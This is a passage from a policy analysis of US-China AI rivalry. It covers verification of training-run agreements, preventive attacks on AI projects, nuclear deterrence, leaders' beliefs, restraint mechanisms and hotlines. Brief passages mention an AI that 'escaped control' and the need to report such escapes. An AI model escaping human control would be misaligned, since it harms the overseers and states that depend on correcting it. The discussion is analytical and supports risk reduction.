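### Three inspections or seven

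Verification also depends on how much doubt a government will accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to check might also spy.

Suppose 70 tremors a year looked suspicious, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 20 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven about 42 percent. The arithmetic doesn't determine which chance is good enough, and Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the superpowers signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

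Opponents of a complete ban exploited the remaining doubt. They pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of how well a cheat could use it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the ones most favourable to cheating.

Daley expects the same arguments over AI, even under a modest agreement that only required the United States and China to declare large training runs and let the other side monitor them. A monitor might ask for chip inventories and records of network traffic, which would also show how quickly the other country could mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks were. As AI got better at analysing such records, the monitor would learn more from them. The inspected state would then want to share less, which would leave more doubt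 about compliance. Domestic opponents would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state verify exactly what information leaves its facilities. Researchers have shown ways to limit leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. Daley also recommends joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades developing methods to verify a nuclear test ban, which is far too long for AI. The checks would also have to be fast, because they give no warning if they find a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

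Even this modest agreement requires both states to want warning. Daley concedes that a leading state that expects a lasting, decisive advantage would have little reason to join. The agreement would be easiest to reach when rivals are roughly level and expect to stay that way, which is also when a preventive attack is least likely.

### Security that stops thieves and blinds rivals

Without an agreement, governments learn about unreleased models largely through espionage. A spy who can read a company's test results may also be able to copy its models, and good security stops spies from doing either. This is why Barnett and Scher hope for the middling level of security described earlier.

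Suddenly tightening security at a laboratory could be dangerous even if nothing else there changed. In the earlier example, when the better warning system gives no alarm, the estimated chance of a breakthrough falls from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. If new security stops the system from detecting breakthroughs, the lack of an alarm is no longer evidence, and the estimate returns to 10 percent. A government whose threshold for attacking is 5 percent would then attack, even though it had learned nothing new about its rival's progress.

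Theft can also reduce a laggard's fear of falling behind, because it lets the laggard copy the leader's models. Strong security takes away that way of catching up, along with the laggard's view of the leader's progress. But leaving models easy to steal is a poor way to reassure a rival, because criminals and terrorists could steal them too.

A better approach would be for companies to lock away their model files and algorithms but report how much computing power they devote to automated research and how their best internal models perform on agreed tests. Rivals would need some way to check these reports, and Daley's cycle of suspicion could begin again. Still, a government that knew roughly what its rival had would depend less on spies, who might also steal the models.

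Barnett and Scher argue that agreements against secrecy need to come early. States could ban data centres on submarines or in bunkers and start tracking the location of every AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' records could help expose hidden sites, because a data centre needs many specialized components besides chips. Registering chips from today would make it harder to equip a secret data centre later. If states waited until a crisis, they would have to account for millions of chips that companies had already sold.

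## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

In the bargaining model, a state attacks a rival that is pulling ahead when it is sure to lose a lot of power soon and a war would settle the matter permanently. Real leaders would be sure of neither, so their decision would depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, whether an attack would prevent that loss, and what they believed about both.

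### How bad it would be to lose

In Perry World House's collection, Fearon argues that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons could tolerate losing the AI race. His reason, described earlier, is that even AGI would not give its owner a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence.

A disarming strike would be hard to carry out. Suppose a state keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate hiding places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, two weapons would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 90 percent, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each weapon. If the defender instead had 400 weapons and the attacker's chance against each stayed at 99 percent, its chance of destroying them all would be about 2 percent.

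This assumes the attacker's failures are independent. But one flaw in the system that carries launch orders could disable every weapon at once, so a cyberattack is the more worrying possibility. Fearon replies that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. States could also isolate their communication systems more strictly from outside networks and combine encryption with printed tables of random codes.

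Some limits would apply to any AI, however intelligent. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no machine can predict the choice. AGI also could not reliably forecast whether a war would turn nuclear, because too many small and hidden events affect the outcome. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike.

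States can evade missile defences. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American defences. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly through orbit can change course unpredictably.

If nuclear deterrence survives, greater economic and military power matters less than it used to. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

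Suppose AGI gives one state much stronger conventional forces, and that state demands a concession from a nuclear-armed rival. The rival would lose 50 by giving in, the stronger state would gain 10 by winning, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If each expects the other to back down unless war breaks out, the rival should resist as long as the risk of war is below 50 percent. The stronger state should drop its demand once the risk exceeds about 9 percent.

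This argument is reassuring about a country's survival but less so about smaller stakes. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. Better targeting might, for example, help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that came second in developing AGI could therefore lose a good deal even if it did not face conquest.

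In the bargaining model, a laggard whose arsenal limits its losses in this way faces a smaller shift in power and has less reason to attack.

### Turning AGI into power

The leader would also need time to turn AGI into anything that could threaten a rival. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines this step in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. To gain from AGI, a state would have to use it for specific valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS thinks this could sometimes be unworkable.

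CNAS describes five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: faster economic growth, greater influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Some of these could weaken a country, particularly if its AI escaped control or the technology divided its society.

Fearon gives the example of an AI that finds a brilliant way to use drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and reorganize the armed forces, and they would disagree about many decisions at each step. The country that makes its arms industry most efficient may gain the most militarily, and doing so depends heavily on politics and organization.

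The delay between the leader's building AGI and turning it into better weapons or defences gives a laggard time to catch up. A frightened laggard could also see this period as its last chance to attack.

Fearon concludes that the fear of wonder weapons does not justify an intense arms race or an attack on a rival's AI. I think that is right about a disarming strike with today's weapons and sensors, as long as both sides keep improving their forces. The argument is weaker if AI advances much faster than the two sides can adapt.

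### Why fear could be enough

Leaders act on what they believe, and they could believe that an AI can carry out a disarming strike even if no AI can. Mueller argues that expectations about AGI matter more to deterrence than how close it is or what it would do.

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, which should make an attacker hesitate but also means the defender can never be certain that its own weapons would survive. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly plan a first strike just because the odds of success have improved modestly. The greater danger is an intense crisis or the start of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. A strike launched out of that fear would be a failure of crisis stability, and it could happen even if no state ever attacked a rival's AI projects.

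Fear alone does not start a war, however. Mueller points out that deterrence also has to fail: leaders must decide that force is a good answer to their problem. Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance b that a rival's AI will cause a loss of 100 if nobody interferes, and a chance e that an attack would prevent that loss. If the attack costs C, including any retaliation, it is worthwhile when

b × e × 100 > C.

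The table applies this condition to three kinds of attack, with illustrative numbers.

| Attack | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss | How likely the loss must seem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 20% | Above 10% |
| Open strikes on a few large data centres | 30 | 50% | Above 60% |
| Open strikes on dispersed projects with stored copies | 30 | 25% | Even certainty is not enough |

Covert sabotage can make sense to a leader who is only mildly worried, because it risks little. An open strike requires much more confidence that the danger is real and that the strike would work, so the dispute over whether MAIM's threats are credible greatly affects the chance of war.

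A leader who expected the loss to be ten times as great would need to think it only 6 percent likely before striking a few large data centres, if the expected harm from striking stayed the same. But a victim that saw the attack as a bid for domination would have more reason to risk nuclear war, so the attacker would have to expect a harsher response.

Uncertainty about cyberattacks could also discourage open war. Fearon notes that a government might not know whether a rival had penetrated its military systems, or whether a failure was sabotage or an ordinary fault. If both sides had this problem, each would be less confident that a complicated operation would succeed. If only one side could find and remove the other's intrusions, it might become more willing to attack.

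### Attacking to keep a monopoly

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most discussion of preventive attack concerns the second case, in which a laggard tries to stop the leader. They identify variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, apply them to AGI, and work through three scenarios. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

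The condition above suggests why. Before anyone has AGI, a laggard has to guess what AGI will do, and it has only ordinary weapons to attack with. Suppose it sees a 30 percent chance of a serious loss, valued at 100, and a 40 percent chance that an attack would prevent that loss. The expected benefit of attacking is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12, well below a cost of 30. A state that already has AGI knows more about what a rival would gain and may have better means of attack. If both chances rise to 70 percent, the expected benefit is 49, which exceeds the cost, and the attack looks worthwhile.

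But the laggard fears subjugation, while the state with the monopoly may fear only a return to equality and so have less to lose. If it would lose 50 from equality instead of 100, the expected benefit of attacking falls to 24.5, and it doesn't attack. A state with a monopoly is therefore most dangerous if it believes its rival would use AGI to overtake it, or if it has come to see equality as intolerable.

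The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is one relevant precedent. During those years, some prominent people in the West proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The United States never did so, and NSC-68, a major policy review in 1950, rejected preventive war. The precedent is only partly reassuring, since the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. An AGI monopoly might give its owner better protection against retaliation.

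CNAS divides the race into four phases according to which states have AGI. The table adds who might have a preventive motive in each.

| Phase | Who might want to attack |
|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | A state that expects to fall behind, though it may still hope to catch up |
| One state is close to AGI | Its rival, to prevent a monopoly |
| One state has AGI | The owner, to keep its monopoly, or the rival, before AGI produces new weapons |
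| Both states have AGI | A state whose AI is improving more slowly |

CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. The two governments might then disagree about which phase they are in. One might believe it is only improving a commercial model while its rival believes a monopoly is weeks away.

CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise could be useful if it showed that intervention would fail or do more harm than good. But if Chinese officials learned of it, they might take it as evidence of a plan to attack. CNAS also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would give Washington an alternative to attacking.

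### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice when rivals tried to build nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when they had fought the rival before, when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged, and when the rival was highly autocratic.

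States have sometimes attacked rivals' nuclear programmes and sometimes considered it but held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States considered attacking China's programme before China's first nuclear test in 1964 and North Korea's reactor in 1994, and India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but none of these attacks took place.

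None of the ten states known to have built nuclear weapons lost nuclear facilities to a foreign air strike before it succeeded. This is only limited evidence that governments usually tolerate a rival's programme even when they badly want to stop it, since the count leaves out programmes that failed because of an attack. It therefore can't show how often a threatening programme provokes one.

The attacks had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but Iraq responded to the Israeli raid with a larger, secret programme. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Bombing a rival's data centres might likewise delay its AI project but leave the rival more determined and its work better hidden.

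The countries whose programmes were bombed in these examples had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which is the biggest difference from the AI case. The closest precedent for an attack between the United States and China may be the Soviet Union's threat to strike Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test. Soviet officials sounded out how the United States would react, but the Soviet Union never struck the sites. A single case gives little basis for estimating how likely an attack would be, and China's arsenal was far smaller then than it is now.

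However, nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on a country's territory. Fearon mentions Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with drones smuggled deep into the country. The attack damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers without provoking a nuclear response. The two countries were already at war, so the attack does not show how a nuclear power would react to a similar raid in peacetime, but it does suggest that a government might expect to carry out a limited strike without facing nuclear retaliation.

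The factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified apply only partly to AI. The United States and China fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and have opposed interests over Taiwan. China is autocratic, so an American attack on Chinese AI would fit the pattern better than a Chinese attack on American AI. But a first nuclear weapon mainly makes a rival harder to attack, whereas superintelligence might allow the rival to dominate. A government that believed this would have more reason to attack than the nuclear record suggests.

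Overall, the record supports Burdette and Demelash's view that open war over AI is unlikely. It offers less evidence about covert sabotage, which Stuxnet showed to be possible without a war. This distinction partly explains why Burdette and Demelash appear to disagree with the proponents of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to interfere with threatening AI projects, mostly by milder means, while Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war, so both could be right.

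### What American and Chinese leaders believe

A leader's private beliefs are hard to establish, and most of the evidence comes from speeches, official policy and the views of advisers. Trump has declared that the winner in AI wins, which suggests he believes in a large first-mover advantage. But Mazarr reports that the US government is confident of staying ahead. If so, it has little need to attack for now, though it might later want to protect what it had gained.

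Beijing seems less convinced that AGI will decide the contest. CNAS considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy, changing mixture of them. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies go first and then follow quickly, in which case it would have no interest in attacking them.

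IAPS adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. It also expects Chinese intelligence agencies to follow American projects closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to stop them. Chinese leaders might therefore have good information about American progress and still misjudge what it would lead to.

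This scepticism probably makes an attack less likely today, but it could fade quickly. If Chinese leaders saw only a 5 percent chance that American AI would cause a serious loss, none of the attacks in the earlier table would be worthwhile. If a striking new model raised their estimate to 70 percent, both covert sabotage and open strikes on a few large data centres would be worthwhile. By then, China might also have spent years on other kinds of AI, leaving it with less chance of catching up.

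Both governments show signs of taking the shared dangers seriously. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists AI among the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House that September. According to an article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but countries cannot manage its most serious risks alone. The article is not a government statement, and talks about safety do not show whether either leader fears domination by the other.

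Telling leaders more about powerful AI may not make them more peaceful. The newsletter Import AI concludes from Burdette and Demelash's revised paper that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who prepare leaders for the technology could therefore also give them a reason to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant seems worse, though, since they could learn the same thing later, in a crisis, with less time to think.

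### How people reason in exercises

Exercises give some idea of how such beliefs might affect decisions. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants face an AI crisis and advise the US president, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Girven, who describes the series for RAND, sees it as a way to bring structured feedback to a still largely speculative field of policy.

RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times and published the results in October 2025. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have crossed the AGI threshold and wanted the government's support.

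The participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. Some discussed ways to speed up American development, including capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

Those who believed in such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief also affected how much time they thought they had. A government that held it could act before anyone had properly checked the intelligence behind its fear.

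Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American progress. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This partly answers the worry about informing leaders, because two people who both expect AI to be extremely powerful can recommend opposite policies, depending on whether they think the main danger is a rival controlling it or everyone losing control of it.

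RAND's main findings describe efforts to counter China's progress but do not mention a military strike. That fits the view that open war is an unlikely first response, though participants in an exercise do not face the fear, secrecy or political pressure of a real crisis. RAND's participants were also advising an American president when American companies were leading AI development or close to it. Chinese officials responding to the same news about an American company would have believed their country was about to lose.

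## Measures that help one kind of stability and harm the other

Before attacking a rival's AI, a government would weigh the attack's chance of success, what it would lose by attacking, and how bad peace would be if it held back. In Perry World House's collection, Mueller sorts measures against attack into three approaches, one for each judgement. "Protect and preempt" lowers the chance of success, "threaten and respond" increases the attacker's expected losses, and "reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. Some measures that discourage attack also give states more reason to build up their capabilities.

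### Protection, threats and rewards

Protection includes the hardening and spare capacity that advocates of resilience recommend. Most of these measures do not depend on what the rival does, so a government bears the burden in advance, including slower research. Mueller warns that incomplete protection may be worth little, because an attacker can choose the weakest point.

Protection is also poor at deterring low-cost attacks. In the earlier table of attacks, covert sabotage cost 2 and had a 20 percent chance of preventing a loss of 100. A leader who thinks that loss is 50 percent likely expects a benefit of 10 from sabotage. If protection cuts the chance of success to 5 percent, the expected benefit falls to 2.5, which still exceeds the cost.

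Mueller groups attacks on a rival's offensive capabilities with protection, but notes that they could start a major war. In terms of crisis stability, these attacks are the danger that the other measures are supposed to reduce.

Threats of retaliation can be cheaper, because the United States and China already have the forces to carry them out. But if a state is losing the race, the threat of losing its own data centres may not deter it from attacking the leader's, because it might welcome that trade. The leader therefore has to threaten wider harm, and its rival may doubt that it would carry out that threat in response to a limited attack.

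Covert attacks are even harder to deter. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but investigators might never trace a cyberattack or a bribed engineer to the country responsible. If retaliation would do 40 units of harm to the attacker and the victim has a 10 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the expected punishment is only 4 units. Raising that chance to 50 percent raises the expected punishment to 20. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks "unequivocally desirable", and unlike most military preparations, this ability doesn't threaten anyone who isn't planning an attack. He adds that an attack subtle enough to hide may also do less damage.

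A victim has months to investigate in a slow takeoff, but in a sudden one the race might be over before the victim knew whom to punish. Threats of punishment can also contribute to an arms race at any takeoff speed, since the weapons needed to punish a rival could be used to attack it first.

The argument for rewards is that states sometimes attack because peace looks intolerable. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. Rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if the recipient misbehaves. Mueller also advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This would require no resources and might calm both kinds of fear, but AI companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

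### Restraint by the leader

Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They call using AI this way "trampling". The restraint they describe lets the leading country keep building AI and aims to make its lead less frightening.

A modest change in China's view of American intentions could be enough to keep the peace. Suppose China's leaders see a 70 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 70 percent chance that Washington would then trample China. Together, these put the danger at about 29 percent. If American restraint lowered the last estimate to 50 percent, the danger would fall to 21 percent. In the earlier bargaining example, the laggard attacked when it thought a sudden loss of power was more than about 24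 percent likely.

Spending money to prove good intentions would not produce that change. Suppose the leader would lose 30 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination. A peaceful leader would spend up to 30 on a gesture that prevented the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 130, because avoiding the war would also let it go on to dominate. China would learn nothing from the payment, because an aggressive leader would pay any amount that a peaceful one would.

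In Patell and Guest's model, a promise of this kind can keep the peace only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Suppose domination is worth 100. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits until it is strong, and breaks it for a net gain of 40. If the penalty is 120, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping the promise.

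The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, which is unlikely to be enough to deter a president. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and tighten the rules that let presidents keep covert operations from most of its members. The Pentagon could reduce secrecy around weapons developed with AI. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Each measure would somewhat constrain an aggressive president, but some could also cause alarm. For example, a new rule on AI-designed weapons might lead Beijing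 to think such weapons were close.

More radically, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it overpowered a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. During a slow takeoff, this would be a serious penalty because the United States might lose its lead without them. After a sudden takeoff, the United States might have so much other computing power that the loss hardly mattered, or it might be able to retake the chips by force. The host could reduce the risk of their being retaken by destroying them at the first sign of an attack. The United States would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

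Weapons could also have limits built into them. Patell and Guest describe "active shields", which could fire only after an enemy had attacked. The owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapons, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be harder to fool, because it would only need to detect its own location. Under another proposal, important assets such as military data centres would shut down automatically if their owner struck first, but a false alarm could then disarm a country that had not attacked.

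The strongest guarantee would be AI that could not or would not help with trampling. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and a rival would have to verify that the known models had this limit and that no secret models lacked it. The models would also have to pass the limit on to any successors they helped build. Patell and Guest warn that a limit nobody could remove might be dangerous, since people may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

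Most of these mechanisms become weaker as the leader pulls ahead. They are more likely to work if the lead is temporary, because the leader's promise of restraint then has to hold only until rivals catch up. Restraint may also reduce the pressure to race, since a laggard that expects to survive coming second has less reason to take risks to come first. But a determined leader could use the calmer period to extend its lead, and its rivals would probably suspect this.

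### Sharing the benefits of AI

A leader could also reduce the incentive to race by promising its rivals part of what AI produces. In the earlier example, a state sped up because the expected gain of 10 exceeded the combined cost and added risk of 7. If the winner had to give the loser 20 of its prize of 100, winning would be worth only 60 more than losing. The expected gain from speeding up would then fall to 6, which is less than 7, so neither state would speed up.

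The effect on the incentive to strike depends on whether the laggard believes it will be paid. In the bargaining model, when the laggard's chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, fighting at once was worth 3.5. Waiting gave it at most 1 this period, so to stay peaceful it needed a future worth about 2.8, which a permanent income of 0.28 a period would provide. If AI made the original stake ten times as large, and war would destroy that growth, this income would cost the leader less than 3 percent of the new total.

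A leader whose economy had grown enormously would thus give up little by sharing. But the laggard could secure only 0.5 by fighting in the next period, so most of the 2.8 would depend on the leader's goodwill. In the gradual decline, the laggard could still secure 3.0 by fighting in the next period, so the leader would have to keep sharing. Promises to share are therefore most credible when progress is slow, which is also when the laggard needs them least.

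A leader could make its promise more credible by handing over something it couldn't easily take back, such as AI technology or ownership of data centres on the rival's territory. Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms as possible rewards, though shared technology, like openness, could help the recipient attack. Sharing medicines and income would be safer, but it would leave the recipient dependent on the leader, which is what the recipient fears.

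### Limits on computing power and automated research

An agreed limit on computing power would restrain the build-up directly. It would also reduce the incentive to strike by slowing the shift in power, provided each side could check that the other was complying. But very low limits, like very low limits on missiles, could increase the relative advantage gained by cheating. Suppose each state can hide 10 units of computing power. If both openly own 100, a state that cheats gains a 10 percent advantage. If a treaty cuts both to 10, the same hidden stock doubles the cheating state's computing power.

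The level would be hard to negotiate because the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, by the estimate given earlier. Beijing might reject a freeze, since it would preserve that ratio. Equal limits at China's present level would require the United States to give up almost 90 percent of its capacity.

Better algorithms would also gradually make a fixed limit on computing power ineffective. Suppose the limit is a tenth of what a dangerous system would need today, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. The limit would last a little over three years. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, it would last about four months. A limit on computing power would therefore need to be paired with a limit on automated research, especially if takeoff might be sudden.

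A limit on automated research would address the cause of a sudden takeoff, but a state could break it by switching its existing chips to that research, which satellites would not detect. To break a limit on computing power, a state would usually have to make and install more chips, which takes months or years and may give rivals time to respond. Even a leader that no longer feared punishment would need that time, so its promise to stay under that limit would retain some value. Rivals would have to rely almost entirely on inspection to trust its promise not to automate research.

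States can also impose limits on their rivals. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms could rent in other countries. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

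One-sided limits, such as chip controls, slow the rival's build-up but can make its chance of winning fall faster. In the slow takeoff with a widening gap, the laggard's chance of winning fell from 0.40 to 0.35 in one period, and the attack test gave 0.80, below the threshold of 1. If chip controls cut that chance to 0.25 instead, the test would give 1.7 and the laggard would attack. Real chip controls probably work more slowly than that and so are less provocative, but they still somewhat reduce crisis stability while improving arms race stability. The improvement may not last if the rival responds by building its own chip industry.

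### Hotlines and warnings of accidents

In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried typed text, which left less room for misunderstanding than a phone call through interpreters. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the USS *Liberty*, which Israel had attacked, and were not joining the war. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check this.

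In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. This is the closer precedent for AI, because an escaped AI system could look like a deliberate cyberattack. A government that quickly admitted losing control of its own AI might prevent retaliation.

A hotline message helps only if an honest state can explain an alarm more convincingly than a dishonest one. In the earlier example of a weak warning system, 26 alarms sounded in every 100 situations, and 8 of them were real. Suppose the suspected state offers an explanation over the hotline, with some evidence, and convinces its rival in two-thirds of the false alarms and a quarter of the real ones. The rival remains unconvinced in 12 alarms, 6 of them real. A government that would attack if the chance of a breakthrough were at least 24 percent now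 attacks 12 times instead of 26.

As with better visibility, the remaining alarms are more convincing, so a government that attacked only when it was at least half sure might now attack in those 12 cases, and it would be wrong in half of them.

Hotlines have little effect on the incentive to build. They suit a sudden takeoff better than most other measures, because a message takes minutes while an inspection takes weeks. But they work only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

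A leader far ahead would still have reason to report an accident that threatened its own country, but much less reason to report a breakthrough. An incident channel can therefore be credible about shared dangers, but much less credible about the breakthroughs that would tempt a rival to attack.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026, Trump and Xi decided to set up a channel for AI talks, and they went further when Xi visited Washington that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' statements, reports that they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

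The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls them the AI Dialogue. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean superintelligence proper, which neither government has agreed to limit.

Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without procedures, the channel could fail in a crisis.

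When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This could help crisis stability by making a "flash war" between automated systems less likely. But the agreement would be hard to verify, and it doesn't restrict how either country develops AI.

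Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. American policy at the end of 2026 therefore combines better crisis communication with a continued build-up. The Cold War hotline likewise opened while both superpowers were still adding missiles. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

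### The measures compared

The table assumes that each measure works roughly as intended. "Before takeoff" marks measures that governments would have to prepare in advance, either because they take too long to set up or because a side that was far ahead would no longer have reason to agree to them.

| Measure | Incentive to strike | Incentive to build | Overall | Before takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
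| Nuclear forces that can survive an attack | Lower | Lower | Helps both | Yes |
| Restraint backed by penalties | Lower | Lower for the laggard | Helps both, but weakens as the lead grows | Yes |
| Sharing income from AI | Lower if the promise is credible | Lower | Helps both, mainly in a slow takeoff | Yes |
| Verified joint limits on computing power | Lower, unless the limits are very low | Lower | Helps both | Yes |
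| Verified joint limits on automated research | Lower | Lower | Helps both, but hard to verify | Yes |
| Ability to trace covert attacks | Lower | Little change | Helps crisis stability | Yes |
| Hotlines and incident notification | Usually lower | Little change | Helps crisis stability | Yes |
| Hardened and dispersed data centres | Lower once finished, higher if added suddenly | Higher | Trades arms race stability for crisis stability | Yes |
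| Threats of military retaliation | Lower for open attacks | Higher for weapons | Trades arms race stability for crisis stability | Largely exist already |
| Sharing AI technology | Less motive, but better means | Lower | Trades crisis stability for arms race stability | Yes |
| Threatened sabotage (MAIM) | Higher | Lower if sabotage works | Trades crisis stability for arms race stability | Yes |
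| One-sided chip controls | Higher | Slows the rival at first | Trades crisis stability for arms race stability | Yes, as they act slowly |
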